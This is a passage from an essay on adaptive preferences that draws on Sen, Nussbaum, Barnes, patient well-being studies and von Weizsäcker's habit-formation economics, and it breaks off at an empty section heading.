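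He doesn't think women's beliefs about their own interests are unimportant, because those beliefs affect what they get. To explain how, he starts with a model from the mathematician John Nash, in which two people gain by cooperating but have to divide what they produce. Say a couple have 10 units of goods between them as long as they stay together. Alone, she would have 1 and he would have 5. If x is her share, and each person's welfare rises in step with his or her goods, Nash's solution is the x that makes

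(x − 1)(10 − x − 5)

as large as possible. That gives her 3 and him 7. If she found work that would leave her with 3 on her own, the solution would give her 4. Her wants needn't have changed at all, only what she could fall back on.

Sen adds two influences that Nash left out. A woman tends to get less if she places little value on her own welfare as distinct from her family's, and if her family doesn't see her work as much of a contribution. A bad deal now may leave her with less education and experience, and so a weaker position later. Contentment can therefore help prolong the deprivation that produced it. Earning money outside the home seems to help women. The researcher Zarina Bhatty studied women who made cheap cigarettes in Allahabad, and most told her that their earnings got them better treatment at home.

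### Vasanti, Jayamma and the women of Andhra Pradesh

Nussbaum developed the capabilities approach partly through conversations with women in India. One of them, Vasanti, stayed for years with a husband who abused her. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also that women who depended on men had to put up with such things. She eventually left, and later spent much of her time helping other battered women report their cases to the police.

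Jayamma worked at a brick kiln in Kerala, where women did heavier work than men for less pay and had no chance of promotion, but she didn't protest. Her husband spent his earnings on himself while hers supported the children, and she also did all the housework. According to Nussbaum, Jayamma accepted this as the way things were, didn't think it was wrong, and didn't waste time wishing for anything else.

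In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum talked with severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently didn't consider themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. Afterwards they pressed the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. When Nussbaum asked them what had changed most, they answered at once that they were cleaner.

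Vasanti's wish for a life without violence was mostly a blocked preference, since she had it all along but for years saw no way to act on it. The women in Andhra Pradesh had never known another way of living, which makes them more like Baber's student who had never heard of Sanskrit. Jayamma is the hardest to classify. She would presumably have taken equal pay if the kiln's owner had offered it, but she was sure that protesting wouldn't get it. In the inequality for job applications, her P was close to zero, and when P is that low it makes no sense to apply, however much you want the job.

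Jayamma seems to have lacked a sense that she was owed anything better. Nussbaum describes women as first coming to see their situation as bad and then coming to see themselves as citizens with a right to a better one. Vasanti knew that her marriage was bad long before she thought of the violence as a violation of her rights. An observer couldn't have inferred her belief about her rights from her choices, because that belief isn't a ranking of options. He couldn't have inferred much from the lack of protest either. Sen observes that severe inequalities often last because the people at the bottom come to accept them as legitimate.

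Elster's fox wanted the grapes before he gave up on them, but many of the women Sen and Nussbaum have in mind never wanted what they lack, because they grew up without it or heard from childhood that it wasn't for them. John Stuart Mill similarly argued that Victorian men wanted affection as well as obedience from their wives, and so raised girls to believe they should submit. Elster's test doesn't work for these women because they have no earlier situation to restore. The only way to find out what they would want with better options is to give them those options.

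### Why Nussbaum won't measure welfare by preference

Nussbaum argues against what she calls subjective welfarism, the view that all existing preferences count equally for political purposes and that a government should base its decisions on some aggregate of them. On this view, she says, Jayamma's acceptance of an unjust wage would be a reason not to change the wage, and women who don't ask for clean water wouldn't need it. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) concludes that some existing preferences, including ones women have about their own lives, are a bad basis for social policy. She is mainly concerned with the basic principles a country might write into its constitution, and she allows that preferences could play a valuable part in other decisions.

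Hardly anyone holds subjective welfarism in its pure form. Most of its defenders would first correct the false beliefs and bad reasoning behind people's preferences. The philosopher Richard Brandt went further and proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly considers the relevant facts without anyone rewarding, threatening or otherwise steering her. He meant this procedure to be free of value judgements. In one of his examples, a man who grew up fatherless during the Depression is now wealthy but still eats stale bread and buys second-hand clothes, which makes his family miserable. Brandt thinks therapy would weaken the man's exaggerated desire to save. Nussbaum asks how anyone can tell that the desire is exaggerated without some view of how much a person ought to care about money.

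Brandt could reply that the therapy settles this, and that whatever desire remains afterward is the right size. But then he can't guarantee that the desire will be any smaller, or that a woman who grew up believing in obedience will end up wanting equality.

Nussbaum also uses the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's argument that laws and institutions help form people's preferences, so a government that justifies its laws by appealing to those preferences is arguing in a circle. Even ownership affects preferences, since people value an object more when they have it and might part with it than when they could buy it. Psychologists call this the endowment effect.

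Nussbaum doesn't want to discount every preference that people have fitted to their circumstances. As a child, she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and she sees nothing wrong with having given that up. Short people, too, generally do well to give up on professional basketball. She thinks Jayamma's case is different because Jayamma has given up safety and fair treatment, which, unlike an opera career, are things everyone has a right to.

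That answer requires an account of what people have a right to, and Nussbaum supplies one in her list of central capabilities. The list includes bodily health and integrity, literacy, political liberties, concern for other people, and practical reason, which is the ability to form a plan for one's own life and think critically about it. If someone has got used to going without one of these and prefers it that way, Nussbaum gives that preference no weight in choosing political principles, though she does count an equally habitual preference for having it. She does this because a list that changed whenever people adapted would be no help in criticising what they had adapted to.

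It can also be criticized as paternalistic. Nussbaum's main reply is that governments should provide capabilities and leave people free not to use them. Someone with plenty of food, for example, may still fast for religious reasons. But the opportunity has to be real, so a girl with a legal right to education doesn't have the capability if the nearest school is too far away to reach.

Nussbaum also rejects the opposite extreme, which she calls platonism. On this view, what people want has no bearing on what is good. She thinks it matters that the women in Andhra Pradesh are happy with the changes and wouldn't choose to go back. Their approval gives her list some support, although she doesn't rest it on that alone.

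### Would they choose something better?

Baber defends the view that a person's good consists in getting what she prefers when properly informed, and thinks Nussbaum has misdescribed these women. On Baber's account, they are making the best of bad options rather than preferring their conditions to better ones, and most of them would choose something else if they knew about it and could get it. A preference theorist can therefore say that they are badly off because they can't have the lives they would prefer. On this reading, Jayamma's silence shows only that she preferred keeping quiet to a protest she expected to fail.

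This seems right about Vasanti and probably about Jayamma. The women in Andhra Pradesh are a stronger example for Nussbaum, because they apparently felt no lack of clean water. Baber can reply that they would have chosen it if they had understood its health benefits, and their later demands support her. But she is then relying on a preference they would have had with better information, and someone has to judge which information and influences may shape that preference. This judgement hardly matters for clean water, where a few facts about disease are enough, but it matters more for a woman who knows all about equal pay and thinks men ought to earn more.

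Baber also argues that even when deprived people do acquire a taste for conditions that others consider bad, they are typically better off having that taste satisfied. Taking away something a resigned person likes doesn't help her if she gets nothing better in return. Nussbaum can agree, since she wants governments to add opportunities rather than take pleasures away. They would still disagree about a woman who fully understands an opportunity and wouldn't want it even if she could have it. It is hard to see what she loses by going without it on Baber's view, whereas Nussbaum's view implies that a state that failed to provide it has still wronged her.

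### Who is the authority on Jayamma's good?

Khader accepts that some deprived people have preferences that help to perpetuate their deprivation, but she objects to describing this as a lack of autonomy. An aid worker who believes that a poor woman's wants aren't really her own has an excuse for not listening to her. Khader instead defines the preferences that worry her as those that are at odds with a person's basic flourishing, were formed in conditions that were bad for it, and would probably change in better conditions.

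Khader also assumes that people generally want to flourish. If a woman seems to be neglecting herself, an outsider should first look at what stands in her way. The outsider may have mistaken a shrewd response to bad options for a distorted want, or may not share her idea of a good life. Khader thinks outsiders should settle such cases by deliberating with the people concerned. Terlazzo (2014) writes in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* that Khader finds Nussbaum's way of drawing up a list elitist.

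Deliberation is harder than it sounds because, as Nussbaum notes, what women say in the presence of oppression is often very different from what they tell people they trust, or from what they do in secret. Jayamma might give one answer in front of the kiln's owner and another to a friend. The presence of an aid worker with a budget could also affect her answer. The people asking should therefore take care over who is in the room, but they should still ask.

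Terlazzo's deeper objection applies to any official account of the human good, including one like Khader's. She distinguishes two kinds of respect. A government shows people primary recognition respect by letting them live according to their own convictions, and Nussbaum's list allows this because nobody has to use a capability. Secondary recognition respect means treating people as authorities on their own good. A state that declares certain capabilities essential to a fully human life withholds this from citizens who have thought about the matter and disagree. Terlazzo's example is a woman who genuinely finds uncut female genitals ugly and wants to undergo cutting. Even if the state didn't stop her, it would officially hold that her conviction could never be compatible with her flourishing.

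People may also be less free to decline a capability than Nussbaum suggests. She counts developed inner abilities as part of having a capability, since someone who never learned to read has no real opportunity to use a shelf of books. Terlazzo imagines a person brought up to think only of her own interests. She has plenty of people to care about but sees no value in caring, and in that sense she isn't able to care. If this is right, nobody can freely decline such a capability unless she already values it, so in drawing up her list Nussbaum is telling people what to value after all.

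Terlazzo also argues that if an adaptive preference is one that results from deprivation and conflicts with the list, people with the same belief are treated differently because of their histories. Two women might both believe, after equally careful thought, that it is wrong for girls to go to school. One grew up with no school to go to, while the other had a good education. Under this definition, the educated woman counts as an authority on her own good, but the deprived woman can get rid of the label "adaptive" only by changing her mind. Terlazzo says, plausibly, that this adds insult to injury.

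Nussbaum has a partial answer. From the late 1990s, she followed the philosopher John Rawls in presenting the list as a political agreement that citizens with different religions and philosophies could all accept. On that basis, a government can guarantee schools without judging anyone's idea of a good life. Terlazzo thinks Nussbaum never quite completed the change, because she kept describing the capabilities as part of what makes a life fully human.

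Still, respecting Jayamma's views doesn't require accepting her lower pay. If the kiln's owner cited her acceptance to justify continuing to pay her less, deferring to it would mostly benefit him. A government can pass an equal pay law without judging what she really wants. Terlazzo's objection is strongest against proposals to overrule a woman's considered convictions or declare them mistaken, and much weaker against proposals to give her another option.

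### Does it matter that a want is adaptive?

The philosopher Dale Dorsey has argued that even if some of the preferences in these examples are poor guides to a person's good, their being adaptive isn't what makes them so. Nussbaum's examples lend this some support. She adapted when she gave up on opera, and it did her no harm. And a woman at Jayamma's kiln who resented her wages would be just as underpaid as Jayamma.

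This is a good reason not to use "adaptive" as a criticism, but adaptation still matters as evidence. If Jayamma accepted her wages because she believed that nothing could change them, her acceptance is a poor guide to what she would choose if they could be changed. Someone may agree with Dorsey that her preferences should count as much as anyone's and still doubt that an observer at the kiln knows what they are.

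### Telling a distorted want from a sensible bargain

A new case is the easiest way to compare these writers' tests. Sen cites a study by Maria Mies of women in Narsapur, India, who made lace at home for the world market. Their employers recruited them as housewives with spare time. The women came to see lace-making as a supplement to their husbands' work rather than real work of their own, so they could not bargain for a fair wage. Suppose a visitor asks one of them about her pay, and she says she is happy with things as they are.

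| Question for the visitor | Based on | How it applies to the lace-maker |
|---|---|---|
| Would she take a better option if it cost her nothing extra? | Baber | If she would accept more money for the same lace, she has been making the best of a poor bargain. |
| What is she able to do and be, whatever she says about it? | Sen | Compare her food, health, schooling and working hours with her husband's. |
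| Has she given up something that everyone has a right to? | Nussbaum | Fair pay qualifies. Being the most famous lace-maker in India does not. |
| Does the want damage her basic flourishing, and would she revise it in better conditions? | Khader | Talk it over with her, away from her employer and her husband. |
| Would she be likely to keep the want after careful thought in better circumstances? | Terlazzo | If she has had other good options and thought it through, stop calling the want adaptive. |
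| Would the verdict change if the same want had a different history? | Dorsey | If the low pay would be just as bad for a woman who had always had a choice, adaptation isn't the problem. |

The visitor may get conflicting answers. A lace-maker might have had a decent factory job, disliked it, and gone back to working at home to be near her children. Terlazzo would have us accept that preference as the lace-maker's own, and Baber could call it a sensible bargain. The pay might still be unfair by Nussbaum's standard, because a woman who wants to work at home doesn't necessarily want to work for less. To find out whether she minds the pay, the visitor could ask what she would do if another buyer offered twice as much for the same lace, still made at home.

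## Disabled people and patients: is contentment after loss a mistake?

At 42, Connie Panzarino was mostly paralysed and could swallow only blended food. She also ran a psychotherapy practice, owned her home, made art by mouth, and took a blender out to dinner with friends so she could eat lobster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) quotes her description of her life and reports that most people with disabilities rate their quality of life highly, and much higher than non-disabled people expect.

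Long-term patients also rate their lives higher than outsiders expect. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, cite an early example from 1978, when Sackett and Torrance asked people about life on dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood of someone whose kidneys have failed. On a scale from 0 to 1, patients rated their quality of life at 0.56, while healthy people guessed 0.39.

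Some philosophers and health researchers have explained these ratings as the contentment of deprived people, which is how Sen explained the Bengal widows' answers.

### Barnes's objection

Suppose a blind woman says she likes her life and wouldn't want to be sighted. An outsider replies that she only feels this way because she has had to make the best of blindness, so her opinion is a poor guide to how well she is doing. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argued against this kind of reply in *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009).

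Everyone adapts to something, and we rarely notice. Nussbaum gave up on opera, and nobody thinks this distorted her judgement. The outsider therefore has to explain why the blind woman's adaptation is suspicious. On Nussbaum's account, an adaptation is suspicious when someone ends up preferring what is worse. But the outsider and the blind woman disagree about whether blindness makes a life worse, so he is dismissing her testimony by assuming that he is right.

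Barnes concludes that anyone who dismisses such testimony needs independent evidence that disability is bad for people, and that without it, the dismissal is likely to rest on bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that we should judge adaptation to disability by the same standards as adaptation to other life-changing events, such as having a child. We don't usually discount a mother's statement that she is glad she had children just because having them is irreversible.

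Begon's *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) also describes a test that Barnes proposes. Under this test, we should distrust a preference produced by a social wrong, such as a hostage's fondness for her kidnapper, but not someone's liking for a fact about herself, such as her sex or sexuality, even if that fact makes her life harder. Barnes treats disability as the same kind of fact. This works better for someone born blind than for a man who lost his legs to a landmine, since his disability is both a fact about him and the result of a wrong that somebody did to him.

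The charge of circularity is more convincing than the test, but it only removes a bad argument. It doesn't show that disability is harmless, and Barnes accepts that no amount of social awareness would fully relieve someone in chronic pain. It also doesn't show that disabled people's judgements are never distorted. Stramondo (2021) argues in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability* that blanket claims of distortion fail on both of the usual accounts of adaptive preference, one based on autonomy and the other on well-being. We therefore have to look at particular people and particular disabilities.

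### What is good for someone and what she is owed

Begon thinks the word "adaptive" has been used to make two different complaints about a preference: that it is a poor guide to what is good for the person who holds it, and that it is a poor guide to what she and other people are entitled to. A widow who goes hungry so that her children can eat may be right about her own interests, because she cares more about her children than about herself or because she will need them to look after her later. A government would still be wrong to conclude that widows need less food.

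This distinction lets Begon defend a version of the capability approach without calling disabled people irrational. In her view, deafness doesn't in itself deprive anyone of a central capability of the kind Nussbaum lists. Deaf people miss out on music, but a good life doesn't require music, and people can communicate as well in sign language as in speech. The serious losses, such as not getting a decent education or a job, come mostly from living in a society designed for people who can hear. A deaf woman who is happy to be deaf is therefore not rejecting anything essential, and her opinion should count when people discuss what a good life requires.

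Suppose that employers have always turned this woman away, and she has decided that meaningful work isn't important. That may be a sensible attitude for her, but Begon would disregard it when deciding whether people have a right to the opportunity to work.

She treats severe paralysis and chronic pain differently, because they take away central capabilities however well society behaves. If someone in chronic pain said that freedom from pain was inessential to a good life, Begon wouldn't let that settle what other people are owed, although she allows that he could be right about his own life. (She doubts that many people hold such views.)

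It is less clear what Begon should say about a man who becomes paralysed at 40 and later says that being able to move around matters less than he once thought. In one passage, she excludes only people who have never had the opportunity they reject, so his preference would count. In another, she excludes preferences formed while the person lacked the opportunity, which would exclude his. He has lived both with and without paralysis, so he seems better placed to compare the two than most people who would be discussing his case.

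### The evidence Barnes asks for

People who think disabled people's contentment is misleading can try to support that view with evidence that doesn't depend on how satisfied people are. The philosopher Daniel Brock accepts that disabled people may be about as satisfied as others, partly because they adapt. But he argues that serious disabilities put valuable activities out of reach and leave people with less control over their lives.

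One reply is that the good things in life come in many forms. A blind person can't look at paintings but may get just as much out of music. The philosopher Jeff McMahan questions this, arguing that if each disability were harmless, a person who had all of them would be no worse off than anyone else, which is impossible to believe. His opponents can answer that one disability leaves plenty of other ways to enjoy art or friendship, and that people are badly off only when those ways run out. Even two severe disabilities may leave more than outsiders imagine. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, wrote that her world of touch "breathes and throbs with life".

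The strongest reply to Barnes comes from surveys of disabled people. Hiller's review of this research, *How Does Disability Affect Wellbeing?* (2023), found that disabled people in wealthy countries are typically satisfied with their lives, but less satisfied on average than non-disabled people. Richard Lucas used a German survey that followed the same people over time, so his results don't depend on anyone's memory of life before a disability. He found that satisfaction fell when people acquired a moderate or severe disability and did not recover during the five years he studied. Even after he allowed for changes in employment and income, it was half a standard deviation below where it had started.

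Hiller also corrects the popular claim that a 1978 study found that people with spinal cord injuries soon become as happy as they were before. The 29 accident victims in that study remembered their earlier happiness as 4.41 out of 5 and rated their happiness about a year after the injury as 2.96.

Some of the loss is due to how society treats disabled people. In one British study, social factors accounted for 73% of the gap in well-being. Hiller doubts that they could account for all of it, because pain and poor sleep lower well-being in many conditions, and changes to workplaces and buildings can't fully remove them.

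This is good evidence against the claim that disability makes no difference to well-being on average, but it doesn't support dismissing disabled people's testimony, because Hiller relies on that testimony throughout. If adaptation had suppressed their complaints as much as something seems to have suppressed the widows', the surveys should have shown little or no gap. According to Hiller, Barnes later wrote that her 2016 book on disability would have benefited from more discussion of the empirical research, though she is less convinced than he is that the studies agree.

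Both sides can explain one of his findings, that in several studies adults born with cerebral palsy or spina bifida were as satisfied with their lives as other adults. Perhaps the disability does them little harm once they have built a life around it, or perhaps they don't miss what they have never had, like the women in Andhra Pradesh who saw nothing wrong with their water. We can't tell which from satisfaction ratings, though in Andhra Pradesh a doctor or a water test could show whether the water was harming the women.

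### A week of dialysis patients' moods

Patients might also say they are happy to reassure their families or to avoid seeming like complainers. Riis and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by measuring people's moods during their daily lives. They recruited 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random times, usually once every 90 minutes, and recorded their mood on a scale from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). The researchers also asked them to recall the week and to imagine living in other circumstances.

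| Average mood, from −2 to 2 | Dialysis patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Recalled at the end of the week | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Imagined for life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagined for a life without kidney disease | 1.16 | (not asked) |

The difference in recorded mood could be due to chance. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.23, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. Healthy people expected dialysis to make them miserable, and their guess was more than a point below the moods patients recorded.

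The table is evidence against two other explanations for the gap between patients and outsiders. If patients tended to exaggerate their happiness when asked about it in general, they should have remembered better moods than they had recorded, but the two averages matched. Healthy people did remember their own week as worse than it was, which may have affected their guesses about patients. But the error was only 0.23, far too small to account for the whole misprediction.

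A shift in the scale is harder to rule out. Someone who has been ill for years may call a feeling "very pleasant" that a healthy person would call "slightly pleasant". Riis and colleagues admit this is possible but doubt that it explains much. In earlier research, some of them had found that the gap between patients and other people was larger on scales with clearly defined points, which people should be less likely to interpret differently.

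Other research suggests that people in poor health sometimes use scales differently. In *The effect of past and present illness experience on health state valuations*, people who rated their own health as low also gave lower values to less severe conditions, and even to full health. Full health is probably not worth less to them, so they may have been using the numbers differently. The wording of the task also affects ratings. *It must be awful for them* (2006) points out that people who rate a single condition, with nothing to compare it to, tend to give noncommittal answers. Because of these effects, a small difference between two groups' ratings may mean little, but the effects would have to be very large to turn a mood of −0.38 into 0.70.

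The dialysis patients also differed from the widows and the fox in that they still seemed to prefer what they lacked. They rated their health much lower than the healthy group rated theirs, so they hadn't come to think of kidney failure as normal. They also believed they would have been happier without it, though they seem to have overestimated how much happier, since they imagined a mood of 1.16 and the healthy group averaged 0.83. Their moods had recovered, but it would be a mistake to conclude from this that they didn't want working kidneys.

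### Patients who recovered

If healthy people mispredict because they have never been ill, people who have been ill and recovered should do better. Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) tested this in *Misremembering colostomies?* In a colostomy, a surgeon brings the bowel through an opening in the abdomen so that waste collects in a bag. Some patients later have a second operation to restore normal bowel function. The researchers surveyed 567 members of the public and 195 people who had had colostomies, 100 of whom had since had them reversed.

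They used the time trade-off, in which people say how much of their life they would give up to avoid a condition. Someone who considers ten years with a colostomy as good as eight years in full health values life with a colostomy at 0.8. This method has an advantage over mood ratings because a year of life is less likely to change meaning than "very pleasant" is.

Smith and colleagues found that former patients valued life with a colostomy much less than current patients did, and about as much as the public did.

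The test that Elster applied to his farm labourer appears to count against the current patients' higher valuation, because patients don't seem to maintain it once normal bowel function returns. But the test depends on people remembering accurately what the other life was like. Smith and colleagues suggest that former patients may instead have relied on a theory about how a colostomy must have affected them. If so, they had forgotten how well they coped, and the current patients' valuation was more accurate.

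The two groups may also have been different from the start. People who expect a reversal may put less effort into getting used to a colostomy, and Hiller suggests that hoping for a cure can make it harder to cope. The former patients may therefore have been unhappier at the time and remember it correctly. To find out, researchers would have to ask people how happy they are before the second operation, then ask the same people afterwards how happy they remember being, and compare the answers.

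### Whose values should a health service use?

These disagreements affect who gets treated. Health economists often measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. They multiply the number of years a person lives by the value of her state of health, where full health counts as 1 and death as 0. Kahneman (2008) said in a lecture that the UK, like most other places, got these values by asking the public, and that the public's answers differed substantially from patients'.

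Suppose we treat the 1978 ratings as QALY values, and a health service can help people with kidney failure in two ways. It can provide dialysis, which gives ten more years to someone who would otherwise die, or buy an imaginary cure, which gives ten years of full health to someone who would otherwise spend them on dialysis.

| QALYs gained per person | With patients' value (0.56) | With the public's value (0.39) |
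|---|---|---|
| Dialysis for someone who would otherwise die | 10 × 0.56 = 5.6 | 10 × 0.39 = 3.9 |
| A cure for someone on dialysis | 10 × (1 − 0.56) = 4.4 | 10 × (1 − 0.39) = 6.1 |

Suppose the same money would buy 5 QALYs in another department. If the service uses the patients' value, it should pay for dialysis but not for the cure, and if it uses the public's value, it should do the reverse.

If the service uses the public's value, kidney patients may lose the treatment that keeps them alive because healthy people rate their lives too low. But if it uses the patients' value, they may lose the cure because they have coped so well, which is also how Sen's resigned woman lost the good diet.

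Patients know more about what dialysis is like than the public does, although a health service might defend asking the public because the public pays for it. Begon's distinction suggests that a health service could believe patients without treating their contentment as a reason to offer them less. Some critics of QALYs would avoid the first problem by counting every year of life equally, whatever the person's health. Dialysis would then be worth ten years, but a cure that didn't lengthen anyone's life would be worth nothing, so these critics would need another way to value such a cure.

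### Before the operation

Riis and colleagues mention someone with a bowel disorder who overestimates how miserable she would be with a colostomy, and so is too reluctant to have one. She formed this preference while both options were open to her, so it isn't adaptive. An observer who trusted only non-adaptive preferences would have no reason to question it, but it is based on a forecast that is probably too gloomy. If she later had the operation and came to think that life with a colostomy was fine, her new opinion could well be more accurate, even though she formed it after losing the alternative.

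An AI adviser that learned only from her refusals would infer that she is better off without the operation. If it had also learned from the general public's ratings, it would probably still agree with her. It would do better to tell her how people with colostomies rate their lives, and to ask what she is afraid of. If she is worried that she could never go swimming again, people with colostomies can tell her whether they swim. If she is afraid of the surgery itself, their contentment is not relevant to that fear.

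## Villages with women leaders: how economists treat tastes that follow circumstances

The dialysis patients were in about as good a mood as healthy people, but they still believed that life would be better with working kidneys. Economists have a simple model in which satisfaction adjusts like this while the person's ranking stays the same. They call it habit formation. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

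c − 0.5h

Here c is how much she consumes and h is how much she is used to consuming. Someone who consumes 3 and is used to 2 has a satisfaction of 2, and so does someone who consumes 6 and is used to 8.

An official who judged welfare by satisfaction would think these two equally well off, although one consumes half as much as the other. They tie only because the poorer one's consumption has recently risen and the richer one's has fallen. Once both are used to what they have, the poorer one's satisfaction is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 and the richer one's is 6 − 3 = 3, so the official would judge the richer one better off. Even then, the gap in satisfaction is half the gap in consumption. If habit counted in full, so that satisfaction was c − h, everyone's satisfaction would end up at zero, whatever they consumed.

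Under the formula, no one prefers less to more. Each woman would rather have 6 than 3, whatever she is used to. An observer could learn this from the women's choices, but not which of the two was worse off.

Habits can also change how people rank different goods. The kings of Prussia had great trouble getting their subjects to eat potatoes, but once they succeeded, the subjects preferred potatoes to other sources of calories. The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013) gives this example of habit formation in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*. He thinks changing tastes create a problem for economists, who judge an economy by how well it satisfies people's preferences. If the economy also shapes those preferences, they are measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. He thinks economists can still use preferences as a measure if they know how those preferences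 change.

### Two places, each preferred by the people who live there

Elster's farm labourer might prefer whichever place he was in. If so, Elster thought, his preferences couldn't help decide where he should live. Von Weizsäcker looks at what lies between the two places. The example below therefore adds a town on the way to the city, and its numbers are invented.

| The labourer's satisfaction with | Countryside | Town | City |
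|---|---|---|---|
| When he is used to the countryside | 10 | 10.5 | 9 |
| When he is used to the town | 9.5 | 11 | 11.5 |
| When he is used to the city | 7 | 10.5 | 12 |

Whether he is currently used to the countryside or the city, he would refuse to move straight to the other, so asking people which is better would only reveal where they live.

He would move from the countryside to the town, however, because 10.5 is more than 10. Once he has settled there he prefers the city, by 11.5 to 11. After two moves, each of which he wanted when he made it, he is living somewhere he would have turned down at the start. No such route leads back, because a man who is used to the city likes both of the other places less. Von Weizsäcker suggests that we can therefore regard the city as better, in a certain sense, without having to decide whether the countryman or the city-dweller has the right tastes.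 (The labourer would still fail Elster's reversal test, since enough time in the countryside would make him prefer it to the city again.)

Without the town, he could not get from either place to the other by steps he wants to take, and we would face Elster's problem again. Von Weizsäcker mostly avoids this difficulty by considering baskets of goods that can vary by any amount, so there is always a smaller step to try.

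### Steps that don't go round in a circle

This way of ranking places would be useless if a series of welcome steps could bring someone back to where he began. In the lecture *Democracy, the Market, and Human Behaviour*, von Weizsäcker (2012) imagines owning a piano and selling it for €500. Once it is gone he values it more, so he buys it back for €700. Then somebody gives him €200. He was glad of all three events, but he ends up with the same piano and the same amount of money as before.

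His tastes in this story are what he calls anti-adaptive, because he values the piano more when he doesn't have it. He thinks people generally lean the other way and value their present situation more than they would if they were in a different one. To define this, he writes ρ(x) for the preferences a person ends up with after living with x for long enough. Her preferences are adaptive in his sense if, for any two options x and y,

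y preferred to x under ρ(x) implies y preferred to x under ρ(y)

and the same holds for "at least as good as". So if she would rather live in Paris than Berlin while she lives in Berlin, she must still prefer Paris once she has moved there. This is a broader idea than Elster's. It covers any preferences that change in this way, including ones that never change at all.

An improving sequence is a finite series of options in which she prefers each option to the one before, judging by the preferences that the one before gave her. Von Weizsäcker proves two theorems about these sequences, at first for a simple model in which tastes catch up with consumption after one period:

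- If preferences are adaptive, and also continuous, non-satiated and regular, then no improving sequence returns to its starting point.
- Suppose that no improving sequence returns to its starting point, that preferences are continuous and non-satiated, and that a person who faces the same prices for long enough ends up buying the same things whatever her tastes were at first. Then there is a fixed function V such that V(y) is greater than V(x) if and only if an improving sequence leads from x to y. It follows that her preferences are adaptive.

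Continuity means that a tiny change in the goods or in her tastes doesn't overturn a strict preference, and non-satiation means that more of everything is always better. With two goods, regularity concerns the curve through all the baskets she likes as much as a given one. It means that if her tastes change, the new curve through that basket either coincides with the old one or meets it only at that basket. With more goods he needs a further assumption, roughly that if she can get from x to z by way of y, she could also get there by way of some mixture of x and z.

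In the abstract of a later article, *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, von Weizsäcker (2014) writes that improvement sequences never go in a circle "if and only if preferences are adaptive". That is true only with the extra conditions, and his own counterexample shows why. A tenant can choose among three flats. When she is used to flat A, she ranks them B, A, C from best to worst. When she is used to B, she ranks them C, B, A, and when she is used to C, A, C, B. Her ranking is consistent at every moment and satisfies his definition of adaptive, but she will happily move from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A.

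The labourer can't go round like this, even though he too has only three places to choose from. He likes each place more once he is used to it, whereas in the formula c − 0.5h people like what they have less as they get used to it. Moving to the town raises his satisfaction from 10 to 10.5, and settling in raises it to 11. Moving to the city raises it to 11.5, and settling in there raises it to 12. Since every move and every adjustment raises his satisfaction, he can never get back to 10. Von Weizsäcker offers this as a short proof for readers willing to measure satisfaction in numbers. The full proof uses only rankings, so it needs many more assumptions.

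### A fixed ranking that nobody ever had

The function V has a strange consequence for anyone who infers wants from behaviour. Suppose a man buys equal amounts of potatoes and bread when they cost the same. His taste for potatoes depends on his habits, so that in any month

potatoes bought ÷ bread bought = √(last month's ratio) ÷ (price of potatoes ÷ price of bread)

If the price of potatoes halves, he buys twice as many potatoes as bread in the first month. As he gets used to them, the ratio rises to about 2.8 in the second month and 3.4 in the third, and eventually settles close to 4.

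An observer who stopped watching after a month would greatly underestimate how far the man's diet was going to change. An observer with years of data, including long spells at many different prices, would wrongly conclude that the man had one fixed ranking of potatoes and bread all along. Von Weizsäcker proves that under his conditions the purchases people settle into satisfy the strong axiom of revealed preference, which rules out cycles of any length in a person's revealed preferences, so the observer would find no inconsistency. The inferred ranking, V, correctly predicts where the man will end up, but it wasn't the taste he acted on in any particular month.

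Consistent choices over a long period are therefore poor evidence that someone's wants have stayed the same. Someone whose choices are inconsistent isn't necessarily confused, either. *A Note on Endogenous Preferences and Adaptive Economizing* (Day, 1986) shows that when tastes depend on experience and market prices are also adjusting, a person can choose rationally every time and still go through cycles or binges.

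### Is the end of the path better?

Von Weizsäcker draws conclusions about welfare from rankings by assuming what he calls the Improvement Axiom. Under this axiom, people prefer an improving path to staying where they are, even though they know their tastes will change along the way, as long as they expect the path won't bring them back to the start. He considers this a weak assumption.

This approach gives a sensible result for Sen's resigned woman, who used to have a good diet and now has a poor one. Her diet got worse because her husband died, not because she took a step she preferred. She still ranks the good diet higher, so returning to it would be an improvement, and her higher satisfaction now doesn't count as progress.

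Christoph Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, points out that adaptive preferences describe drinking and smoking habits rather well, but that the Improvement Axiom is much less plausible for these habits. Someone may want a first cigarette out of curiosity, want each later one more than the last, and end up on a pack a day that he would be very unhappy to give up. A non-smoker who could see the whole path in advance might well refuse the first cigarette.

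Vanberg also worries about what a government could do with V. If the city is better for the labourer, an official might think it kinder to put him on a train than to wait for him to go by way of the town, just as a parent might force a child to practise the piano. This would be an unfortunate use of von Weizsäcker's theory, which he means to protect individual freedom. Vanberg adds that if what matters is that people make their own choices, economists don't need a single correct ranking, and it doesn't matter whether preferences are adaptive.

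This seems right to me about coercion in the labourer's case, but a government deciding where to build a railway can't leave the matter entirely to individual choice.

Evaluating a new railway requires comparing ways of life that people will come to prefer only after the railway has changed them. Von Weizsäcker thinks markets handle this better than votes do. A majority may reject a new product in advance, but an entrepreneur can sell it anyway, and people whose tastes then change will agree that it was an improvement. Someone who has taken up smoking might say the same about cigarettes, though, so their agreement may not show that they are better off.

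### Stable tastes and chosen tastes

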